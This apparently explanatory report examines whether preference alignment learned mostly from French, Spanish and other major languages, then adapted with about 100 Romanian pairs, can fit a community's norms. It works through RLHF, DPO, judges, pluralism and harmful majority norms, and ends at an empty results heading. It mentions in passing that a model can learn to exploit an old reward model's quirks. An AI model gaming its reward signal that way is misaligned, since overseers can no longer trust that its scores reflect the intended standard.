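# Can preference alignment be culturally and community-specific when it is learned from a few samples in another language?

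## How a model learns preferences in a language with little data

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. Developers have people or another model choose between two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Most of the available comparisons are in English and a few other major languages. For other languages, researchers have looked for methods that let a model learn most of what it needs from the major languages and only a little from the target language. It is an open question whether such methods can fit a model to a particular community's norms as well as to its grammar.

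In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) trained BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion parameters, on preferences in French, Italian, Spanish and Catalan, then adapted it to Romanian with 100 comparisons. An automatic judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's on 62.75% of test prompts. Standard tuning on 100 Romanian comparisons alone reached 57.33%. Lin and colleagues add that their method "does not guarantee culturally appropriate or community-specific alignment", since it may carry the biases and normative assumptions of the large languages into the small one.

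What we can conclude about Romanian speakers from those five extra points depends on who made the comparisons and how the judge got its standard. In this case both trace back to a chatbot, as going through the training step by step will show.

### From comparisons to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred response. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website on which the French government collects such pairs from the public. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a small group of native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated the answers of nine models from 1 to 10, and the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each question became the pair. In both projects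 people judge only responses that models produced, so if every response to a prompt misses a local custom, the labels can't record that.

To learn from the labels, developers need a theory of how preferences produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 as

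$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about broken heating, and a formal draft has a score of 2 while a chatty one has a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formal draft should win 73% of comparisons. With equal scores it would win half of them, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters: scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

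The Bradley–Terry formula has one score per response, shared by everyone whose choices are in the data. It therefore cannot distinguish a population in which each person chooses the formal letter 73% of the time from one in which 73% of people firmly want that letter and 27% firmly want the other.

Nobody observes the scores themselves, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the following loss, in which $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

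$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, grows as the model drifts from its starting version, known as the reference model. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made it famous with *InstructGPT*, a version of GPT-3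 tuned first on answers written by people and then on human rankings of model outputs. Raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a separate reward model adds another possible source of error, and that a poor one can badly distort the final result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not need a separate reward model.

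Their argument starts from the penalised objective of RLHF. For any reward function, the best possible model under that objective has a simple form: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model, the reference model and the preference pairs. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the language model now gives to response $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss for one pair is then

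$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability before training, and raises this ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the formal letter and halves that of the chatty one, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the model's implied probability of choosing correctly rises from one half to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update.

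Neither RLHF nor DPO uses the reason for a choice. A person may have picked the more formal of two letters for its politeness, its length or its correct spelling, and the label would be the same. Features that didn't affect the choice tend to average out over many varied pairs, but with 100 pairs there is much less to average over.

### Why preference data are unequal

Languages differ enormously in how much text is available for a model's first training. According to *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), English makes up 45.9% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, while Romanian makes up 0.56% and Kannada, a language with some 64 million speakers, 0.012%. This text exists before anyone sets out to train a model, whereas preference labels have to be made. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) notes that labels in principle require human judgments, and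 that developers should ideally collect new ones from time to time because a model can learn to exploit the quirks of an old reward model. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent in many languages".

Public voting sites have the same imbalance. One release of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, covers 126 languages. According to *mR3* (2025), 52% of the votes are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese, which leaves about a quarter for the other 122 languages. Even French accounts for only 1.5% of the conversations in an earlier Arena release. The French government's voting site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, but that took state funding and over 300,000 visitors.

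Some preference data exist but are private. Termignon and colleagues note that companies with popular chatbots probably hold large multilingual collections, which outsiders cannot use. *CAPO* (2025) lists four academic projects that had built multilingual preference sets but not released them. Guo and colleagues found only a few public sets that were not translated from English and had responses judged by native speakers. In September 2026, *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) still listed insufficient human preference data in many languages as an obstacle.

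### Ways round the shortage

The simplest approach is to translate an existing preference dataset. *Vorbești Românește?* (Masala, Ilie-Ablachim et al., 2024) translated HelpSteer, an English dataset, into Romanian and ran DPO on 15,000 samples. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) did the same for Basque with UltraFeedback, another English dataset. The translated data keeps the original labels, so a choice between two English answers becomes a training example in Romanian or Basque, whether or not a local reader would have chosen the same way. Translation also leaves traces in the wording, which linguists call translationese, and a model can learn these too.

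*CAPO* pairs each raw machine translation with a human editor's correction of it and treats the correction as the preferred response. The preferences therefore come from human judgments in the target language, though these are judgments about correctness and fluency.

A second remedy is to have a model do the labelling. Lin and colleagues took their Romanian comparisons from Okapi, a dataset that Lai and colleagues built this way. A model generated most of the instructions in English from a small stock of human examples, and ChatGPT translated them into 26 languages. Language models wrote four responses to each instruction in the target language. ChatGPT then translated the responses into English and ranked them by correctness, coherence and naturalness. No Romanian speaker chose between responses. Lai and colleagues had the responses ranked in English because ChatGPT worked better in that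 language, and they acknowledge that the result may not reflect what people in each language would have supplied.

Dang and colleagues tried to avoid translationese. For each prompt, they paired an English answer machine-translated into the target language with an answer that a stronger multilingual model wrote directly in that language. A reward model labelled the pairs, ranking the translated answer lower in 91% of cases. Such data should teach a model to write more naturally, but they contain little information about which of two equally natural answers people in Turkey or Vietnam would prefer.

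One can also reuse a reward model from another language instead of collecting new preferences. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on preferences in one language, the source, and applied them directly to answers in the target language, in which the aligned model will write. These terms have become common. English is the natural source, and *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) calls English preference data a *lingua franca* for reward models. The approach assumes that a good English answer remains good in Spanish translation. Wu and colleagues think this assumption is mild, but they add in a footnote that judgments may differ more across languages where culture-specific factors are involved, and those cases matter most for a community with its own norms.

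Few-sample adaptation, the approach in the Romanian case, combines plentiful data from source languages with tens to hundreds of preference pairs in the target language. The simple version trains on all source languages together and then continues on the target. Lin and colleagues use meta-learning, which prepares the model for that second step. In each round, the algorithm picks a source language, makes a trial update on a few of its pairs, and tests the updated model on other pairs from the same language. It then adjusts the model's starting point so that the trial update would have worked better. After hundreds of rounds, the model should need only a short training run to adapt to a new language. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) instead uses the model's internal activations, in which preferred and rejected responses form separable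 clusters, so fewer labels are needed.

All of these methods operate in what could be called a foreign-language setting, because the target language is foreign to the data from which the model learned most of its preferences. Romanian is foreign in this sense even though the model's users know the language and the model may write it quite well. In the DPO experiments of Lin and colleagues, each source language supplied 12,000 samples and the target language 100. The 100 pairs might teach the model preferences particular to Romanians, or they might only help it apply in Romanian the preferences it had already learned from French and Spanish.

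### Win rate, judges and reward accuracy

Researchers in this field mostly report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The comparison model is usually the version before alignment, so 50% means no improvement. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, so the gap between 57.33% and 62.75% is about 54 prompts. *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026) also uses 1,000 prompts and a shared starting model in its evaluation, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

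The judge is sometimes a person, but more often a large general-purpose model or a reward model. Wu and colleagues asked native or advanced speakers to compare answers, but because of the cost they did so for only some language pairs, with 100 or 250 prompts each. Dang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a different model for the training labels, to avoid a known bias; the two models agreed on 87.3% of comparisons across 23 languages. Lin and colleagues used a separate reward model that they had trained on the entire preference dataset. For Romanian, that judge learned from ChatGPT's rankings, which were also the source of the 100 training pairs. The higher win rate is therefore good evidence that the method recovers the standard behind those rankings from few samples, but not evidence about what Romanians prefer.

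General-purpose models used as judges can also miss faults that would be obvious to a speaker of the language. Masala and colleagues told GPT-4o to penalise answers that were not in Romanian, but it gave English answers largely the same scores as before. They had to detect the language with separate software and set the scores of non-Romanian answers to zero.

A win rate also depends on the prompts. For open-ended questions, Dang and colleagues used 200 test items from a collection whose makers had avoided culturally specific and geographic references. This is sensible for comparing general quality across 23 languages, but a model could do well on the test even if it had learned nothing about local norms.

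Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Measuring it involves no new text, and guessing yields 50%. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English pairs from online forums and measured their accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs. These test pairs were machine-translated from the same English dataset and kept its original labels. High accuracy on them would show that a reward model can recognise an English-language forum's preferences in Korean, but Korean readers did not help decide which answers counted as correct.

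## What culturally appropriate and community-specific alignment would require

In the caveat to their method, Lin and colleagues name two standards, and a model could meet one without the other. A response is culturally appropriate if it fits the norms that the people concerned have for that situation. Alignment is community-specific if the model matches a community's preferences even where they differ from those in the source data. French, Spanish and Romanian manners coincide in many situations, so a model with purely French and Spanish preferences will often respond appropriately in Romania, even if it has learned nothing from Romanians.

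Both standards refer to a particular group of people. Researchers have usually picked out the group by its language or its country.

### Language, nation, culture and community

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers, none of which explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on proxies instead, with 37 studying a region, 35 a language, and 17 both. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this sociologically problematic but practically useful, since the papers usually aimed to show that models represent non-Western practices poorly. A rough division is enough for that, but fitting a model to a community is more demanding.

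French is a poor proxy for culture. Schools and government offices use it in both Quebec and Senegal. Senegal is a mostly Muslim country where most people also speak Wolof, while Quebec has a Catholic past and a strongly secular public life. Good advice on greeting an elderly neighbour or planning a wedding meal will differ between the two. Preference data labelled "French" could come from either place, or only from France.

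Arabic is an official language in more than twenty states, but Keleg (2025) argues in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* that developers of multilingual and Arabic-specific models widely assume a single Arab culture. That assumption looks obviously false once stated, and *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) provides evidence against it with a preference dataset covering social etiquette, religion, food, hospitality and other topics. On four aspects of behaviour with entries from 15 or more countries, the preferred norms differ systematically between countries, despite the shared language and religious tradition. A model tuned on pooled Arabic preferences would learn a mixture of these norms that might suit nobody.

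Dividing the data by country helps in the Arabic case, but countries are not uniform either. Most Romanians are Orthodox Christians, and a minority are Baptists. They share a language, a state and much of their everyday culture, but they differ about alcohol, icons and prayers for the dead. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 tests of cultural competence and found that several equated nation states with cultures. It also criticises treating individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture. If a Romanian Baptist labels 100 comparisons, the labels come from a Romanian speaker but may mislead a developer about Orthodox funerals.

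In this report, a community is a group of people who share norms and could recognise or contest a claim about those norms. It may be smaller than a language or a nation, or cut across several. Culture is the wider set of practices, meanings and values that these people draw on. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that every person belongs to several cultures (professional, religious, regional, political) and that the situation determines which of them matters. For example, a Baptist nurse may want a model to answer her as a nurse in some situations and as a Baptist in others.

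### One prompt, four answers

People who call a model "culturally aligned" may mean that it writes the language well, knows facts about the culture, respects the culture's norms, or agrees with the culture's values. A model's response to a single prompt can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

Suppose someone writes in Romanian that a neighbour has died and asks what flowers to bring to the funeral. By custom, Romanians bring an even number of flowers to a funeral and an odd number to a birthday. A fluent model might recommend seven white roses in faultless Romanian, which would embarrass the user at the funeral. A model with more knowledge could state the custom correctly but dismiss it as superstition and advise the user to buy whichever bouquet looks best. A model that followed the custom would recommend six or eight flowers, and perhaps a candle. Another could recommend the same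 flowers and add that the user should give food to the poor in the neighbour's name, because this helps the neighbour's soul. Many Orthodox Romanians would agree, but a Baptist family would find this advice out of place.

The person asking needs an answer that recommends six or eight flowers, and the model can usually give such advice without sharing the mourners' beliefs. People can respect a norm even if they disagree about the reasons for it, so respect for norms is an easier target for alignment than agreement with values.

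*ExCAM* (2026) makes similar distinctions in its instructions to annotators, which list wrong information about traditions, a lack of understanding of norms, misrepresented values and stereotyping as examples of cultural errors. These errors require different kinds of training data. If an annotator chooses between the advice about seven roses in good Romanian and the same advice in broken Romanian, the model can learn only fluency from the label. To learn the custom, it needs a pair of equally well-written responses, one with an even number of flowers and one with an odd number. To learn respect, it needs two responses that both state the custom correctly but differ in how they treat it. A set of a hundred preference pairs might contain many comparisons that teach fluency and none that teach the custom or respect for it.

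### What a method would have to show

A method that claims community-specific alignment should above all succeed on local differences, which are comparisons where the community's preference is the opposite of the one implied by the source data. Average scores can hide complete failure on these comparisons. Suppose a community disagrees with the source data on 20 of every 100 comparisons. A reward model that has learned the source preferences imperfectly might get 60 of the 80 shared comparisons right and all 20 local ones wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. If further training raises the 60 to 70, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model still gets all 20 local differences wrong.

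Something close to this happens in practice. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) started with a reward model trained on broad preference data and tuned it separately on the choices of people in seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. Tuning on all of a country's pairs raised average accuracy from 59% to 62%. On the pairs where people in the country had disagreed with the original model, the tuned model was right only 27% of the time. The original model gets all of these pairs wrong by definition, so tuning did change some of its choices, but its accuracy on them is still well below chance.

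Some of these disagreements come from careless or inconsistent labels rather than culture, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, and their method gives less weight to the pairs that diverge most. To establish a local difference, one would want several community members to make the same choice and people from the source population to make the opposite one.

Second, alignment would have to fit the variation within a community. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) use cultural consensus theory, a technique from anthropology. It measures how closely each pair of people agree in their answers to a set of questions, then calculates how much of this agreement a single shared pattern can explain. A high share suggests a common view, and a low share suggests several views or none. They applied the technique to survey respondents in ten countries and to ten language models, prompting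 each model in six ways to answer for a given country.

On religious values in the five more ethnically diverse countries, the models' consensus matched the people's on every question, but the models understated dissent. The shared pattern explained 17 percentage points more of the variation among the models' answers than among the people's. On science and technology in the same countries, the models' consensus matched the people's on only 36% of questions, yet the models still agreed with each other more than people did. The exact sizes of these gaps don't mean much, because ten models with six prompts each are an odd substitute for a population. But the gaps do show that a model can match average opinion and still overstate how much a country's people agree.

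A model should also be tested on questions that members of the community actually ask. Adilazuarda and colleagues use the term *aboutness* for the topics that people in a culture consider relevant, and report that research on language models has left it largely unexplored. The questions in Okapi are mostly machine-written, so Romanians may never have asked them. Such a collection could include requests for help with an American college application and omit the memorial meal that an Orthodox family holds forty days after a death. Good answers to the first kind of question are weak evidence that a model can answer the second.

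Finally, members need a way to correct the result. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF and similar methods fix the training signal when the data are collected, so that a deployed model follows a snapshot of preferences while its users and their world keep changing. Even a perfect snapshot goes out of date. An imperfect one, built from 100 comparisons, will contain mistakes that only members can spot, and a complaint has an effect only if somebody with the power to retrain the model acts on it. (Who may speak for a community in such a process is a difficult question of its own.)

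### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want models to serve people with different values often use a classification from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
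- A steerably pluralistic model takes a perspective as an extra input and gives a response that faithfully reflects it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

For the funeral question, an Overton-pluralistic model would describe both Orthodox and Baptist practice. A steerable model would describe Baptist practice if the user mentioned that the family was Baptist. If one Romanian speaker in fifty followed Baptist customs, a distributional model would give the Baptist answer to a random one in fifty users, even though nearly all of those users would be asking about an Orthodox funeral. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey, and it suits that purpose much better than giving advice.

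*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Few-sample adaptation is a crude version of it because developers steer the model once, during training, towards whatever group supplied the preference pairs, and every user of the language gets the same steering. A steerable model should succeed on local differences. Fit with internal variation is closer to the other two types of pluralism, but only if the reference group is the community itself. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this condition explicit by adding a second question, whose judgments define success: those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. The review identifies an Overton-pluralistic model conditioned on a group as a neglected possibility. For Romanian, such a model would cover the range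 of views that Romanians consider reasonable and leave out views found only elsewhere.

The classification does not cover the other two requirements. All three definitions take the prompt and the model as given, so they leave out whether anyone in the community would ask the prompt and whether members can change the model afterwards.

Standard preference training is poorly suited to all three types of pluralism because it uses a single shared score, which Sorensen and colleagues say treats human variation as noise. They also present evidence that standard alignment may reduce a model's distributional pluralism.

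### The argument for following local preferences

So far the discussion has assumed that a model ought to follow local preferences if it can. One can write the case for this as an argument with three premises:

1. What is appropriate in a situation depends on the norms of the people involved.
2. A model that serves people should act appropriately towards them.
3. Members' choices between responses reveal their norms.

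If all three premises are true, developers should train on community members' choices and let those choices override the source data where they conflict. Each premise has well-known objections.

### Does appropriateness depend on local norms?

The most developed defence is in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024). In their theory, a behaviour is a norm in a group if the group conventionally approves of it or disapproves of its opposite. Conventions persist because people follow precedent, so their content can be arbitrary, like the association of an even number of flowers with sadness. Appropriateness varies with the situation (a cinema or a street), people's roles (a friend or a stranger) and the culture.

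Leibo and colleagues illustrate the role of culture with a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, phones an old college friend who lives there and stays at her house. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where another college friend lives, she would have hesitated because she would not have known whether a sudden call was welcome or rude, or whether the friend would feel obliged to entertain her. A model with French and Spanish preferences is in much the same position when it answers in Romanian, but its answer may show no sign of uncertainty.

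Someone who believes in universal moral standards will object that some questions, such as whether parents may force a daughter to marry, do not depend on custom. A relativist might reply that societies disagree about such matters, so there is no standard above them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that disagreement among reasonable people is a reason to be unsure whether there are normative facts independent of what people think, whether these hold absolutely or only relative to some frame of reference, and whether we could come to know them. Relativism therefore remains possible, but disagreement does not establish it.

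The premise does not require moral relativism, however. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a model has to respect social and legal norms as well as moral ones. An act may be morally fine but illegal, like taking food from a supermarket's bin, or socially unacceptable, like talking much too loudly in public. Someone who believes in universal morality can accept this. Even if there were a universal duty to comfort the bereaved, people would still need a local convention to know what counts as comfort.

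Leibo and colleagues want to go further. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, they hold that people learn morality as a "thick" whole, full of local detail, and do not build it on a core that all humans share. People react to violations of the local parts as strongly as to violations of the parts other cultures accept. This is plausible as psychology, but it leaves open whether some parts are better justified than others. The premise is therefore secure for etiquette, forms of address, ritual and much else that a chatbot deals with every day, but contested for rights and harm. This distinction is hard to apply because members of a community may not draw the line between secure and contested matters where an outsider would.

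### Harmful norms and minorities within minorities

Leibo and colleagues do not claim that appropriate behaviour is always good. They mention slavery, which involved conduct that people at the time considered appropriate. They also cite a finding by Babcock and colleagues (2017) that women volunteer for, are asked to do, and accept more than their share of thankless tasks. A model that always acted appropriately would help sustain such arrangements.

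Political philosophers have discussed the same problem for human institutions. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that because many cultural norms concern marriage, family life and inheritance, giving a group's culture special protection can strengthen men's control over the women in it. Those who speak for a group are often its older men. Women, dissenters, converts and gay members may therefore be minorities within a minority, and deferring to the group can leave them worse off.

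Preference training has a version of this problem because of how it combines raters' judgments. Suppose a young woman writes that her parents want her to leave university and get married, and asks how to refuse. If 70% of raters from her community prefer a response that tells her to obey, the Bradley–Terry model scores that response about 0.85 higher than the alternative. Training then makes the model more likely to advise obedience to every user, including the woman who asked. The other 30% of raters only narrow the gap, and if each pair has only one label, the data won't show that they disagreed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority judgments will almost certainly cause harm.

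A defender of local preferences can answer that there is no neutral alternative. A model that does not follow this community's norms will follow those in the source data, and people in Paris or San Francisco have no obvious authority over families elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum examine this worry about imposed values and find it strongest when it is framed as a worry about coercion. It then depends on whether a model's alignment can really coerce its users, which they regard as unsettled. It seems relevant that an English speaker who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another, while speakers of a small language may have only one that works well. But this lack of alternatives supports both sides, because the young woman with a single adapted model cannot switch either.

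Leibo and colleagues propose dividing authority over models, which they call polycentric governance, a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Individuals would adjust their own assistants, communities would shape the models they use, companies would limit what communities can change, and governments would regulate all of them. A community could decide how a model speaks to elders, while the government could decide by law what it tells someone facing a forced marriage. The proposal is sensible, but in making it they concede the objection, because the limits no longer come from the community's preferences.

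Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change how developers combine judgments. Developers could choose annotators from among the people whom a harm would affect most, or give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a contractualist approach, in which a model follows standards that the people affected have negotiated and that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, the judgments of young women would count most in the marriage case. The premise that a model should act appropriately would then hold only within limits that the people affected could accept. These limits make no difference to the choice of flowers, but they may reverse the majority's answer on family law.

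### Do choices reveal norms?

Pairwise comparisons may capture norms that interviews and written guidelines would miss. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't. Few people could say exactly how close to stand to a stranger, but they readily agree when someone is standing too close. Much of what makes a condolence letter sound right is also implicit, but a native speaker who can't write down the rule can still choose the better of two letters.

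One reason a choice may not reveal a norm is that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. Someone with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have, and their contentment is then poor evidence that the situation is good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that it is unclear that a model should satisfy a preference shaped by oppressive or addictive surroundings. Milder cases could arise in language technology. People who have only seen stiff, half-translated software in their own language might come to expect a computer to sound that way, and prefer the stiff response when an annotation form offers them a choice.

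A rater's choice may also reflect somebody else's standard. Leibo and colleagues observe that raters often work more like a jury than like voters, because a company gives them a rubric and asks them to apply it whether or not they agree with it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe most labels as judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as whether a response is helpful or harmless by some stated criterion. Judging this is different from judging what would be good for oneself or what is best all things considered. For example, a Romanian who carefully applies an American company's rubric produces Romanian-language data that reflects an American standard.

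Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence about values and should not themselves be the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference gives only partial, context-dependent information about these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people can easily weigh one consideration against another, but doubt that a model of preferences in one context will generalise to others. This doubt is particularly relevant to few-sample adaptation, where about a hundred judgments from a few contexts have to guide a model's responses to everything its users may ask.

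Developers can address part of the objection by changing the question they ask. Answers to "Which response do you prefer?" are likely to mix taste, habit and obedience to the rubric. Developers could instead ask "Which of these could you properly say to a widow in your village?", which calls for a judgment about a norm that the people who live under it are well placed to make. Adaptive preferences are harder to address. Anyone who discounts another person's stated preference as adapted has to decide that they know better than that person, and an outsider who does this is again open to the charge of imposing values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aligning models with the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but they think this leaves cases of genuine value change unresolved.

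The original argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Members' choices are good evidence about local conventions, especially if the question is about the convention. They are weaker evidence about what members value on reflection. A majority preference does not settle what the model should do on matters of serious harm.

### Does cultural alignment turn people into stereotypes?

Another criticism is that a model should not apply a community's norms to individuals, even though communities do have norms. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a broadly defined attribute can erase differences among the people it is supposed to represent. *ExCAM* counts the assumption that all members of a culture share the same beliefs as an error, however common those beliefs may be.

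Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with the World Values Survey, a large international survey of opinions. They gave seven models 55 of its questions and a short profile of a real respondent that included age, education, occupation and continent. For five models, the profile brought the answers closer to the respondent's own, raising the average correlation by 0.03 to 0.27. Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the simulated person or the real one was closer to the typical answers of the respondent's demographic group. If the models had preserved individual differences, the simulated person should have been closer about half the time. For these five models, it was closer in 55% to 83% of cases.

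Some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who knows only a stranger's age, education and continent will make the smallest average error by guessing near the middle of the group. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of the remaining models, the profile made the answers less accurate and still moved them towards the centre for 69% of people, although the statistical link to demographic groups was weaker here. The form of the information also mattered. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation in which similar facts came up gradually, the share of people drawn towards the centre by GPT-5.1 fell from 81% to 32%. Most of these conversations were synthetic, but a check on 80 real ones found a similar reduction in three of four models.

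Zhong and colleagues studied prompts, and preference tuning may behave differently, but the informational problem is the same. A hundred preference pairs from Romanian speakers are evidence of what Romanian speakers prefer in general, not of what the person typing prefers. A model that applies these general preferences to every user will be wrong about users who aren't typical, such as the Baptist.

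AlKhamissi and colleagues bring a more radical objection from anthropology. In this view, people enact, dispute and change culture in particular situations. Representing culture in a dataset as a set of shared preferences means assuming a coherent, bounded group. Anthropologists have long criticised that assumption as a form of essentialism, the belief that a group has a fixed inner nature. If this objection is right, cultural alignment has a problem beyond inaccurate stereotypes, because there is no stable culture for the model to match.

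This seems too strong as an argument against every attempt. Leibo and colleagues also hold that norms are local, contested and liable to change quickly, yet they expect people in a given situation to know roughly what others will approve of. A Bucharest florist can tell a customer how many roses to buy for a funeral, even if some families already ignore the custom and it disappears in fifty years. The anthropological view does rule out claims without a date or a setting, such as "Romanians prefer formality".

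It also suggests that data collectors should record more than which response a rater preferred. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite anthropologists' distinction between thin description, in which an outsider reports that people of a certain type behave in a certain way, and thick description, which includes those people's own account of what they are doing and why. A bare preference pair contains less than either, because it records a choice with no person, situation or reason attached. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks treat ambiguity and dissent as data instead of averaging them out. A collector could do this with little extra work by asking each rater what kind of occasion they had in mind and whether anyone they know would choose differently. The model can also ask the user whether the family is Orthodox instead of guessing from the language of the prompt.

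## Experiments that transfer preferences from one language to another

Experiments on cross-lingual transfer could offer signs of whether about a hundred local preference pairs can teach a model a community's own preferences. Lin and colleagues test this most directly, because they designed their method for languages with very few pairs and compared it with simpler ways of using the same data.

### How the meta-learning works

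Lin and colleagues treat each language as a separate task. Write $\omega$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau)$ for the preference loss on pairs in language $\tau$. Their algorithm is a version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a technique from 2017 that looks for parameters from which a little training on any one task works well. A round of it has four steps:

1. Pick some source languages, say French and Spanish, and draw a few preference pairs from each.
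2. For each language, make a trial update from the current parameters: $\omega_\tau = \omega - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau)$.
3. Draw fresh pairs in the same language and compute the gradient of the loss at $\omega_\tau$, which is the direction that would have improved the model after its trial update.
4. Throw the trial models away and move the original parameters along the average of these gradients: $\omega \leftarrow \omega - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_\tau \nabla \mathcal{L}(\omega_\tau;\tau)$, where $B$ is the number of languages picked.

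An exact version of step 4 would also account for the effect of $\omega$ on the trial update. This requires second derivatives, which Lin and colleagues leave out to save computation.

Meta-training BLOOM takes 400 rounds and 23 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Ordinary DPO on 100 preference pairs then adapts the model to the target language in about half an hour. A second version of the method meta-trains a reward model, adapts it to the 100 pairs, and then uses it for reinforcement learning.

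If $\alpha$ is zero, there is no trial update, and the algorithm reduces to joint training on all source languages. For example, suppose the model has a single parameter, the French loss is $2\omega^2$ and the Spanish loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\omega-1)^2$, so the best value is 0 for French and 1 for Spanish. Joint training settles at 0.2, near the French optimum, because the French loss is steeper. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one trial update removes 80% of the error in French but only 20% of the error in Spanish. Meta-learning therefore settles at 0.5, since one update from there removes most of the French error.

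The algorithm finds a starting point from which the model can easily adapt to the differences among the source languages. If those languages differ in grammar and vocabulary but their labels all follow one standard of a good answer, meta-training does not train the model to adapt from one community's standard to another's.

### Results with 100 to 40,000 pairs

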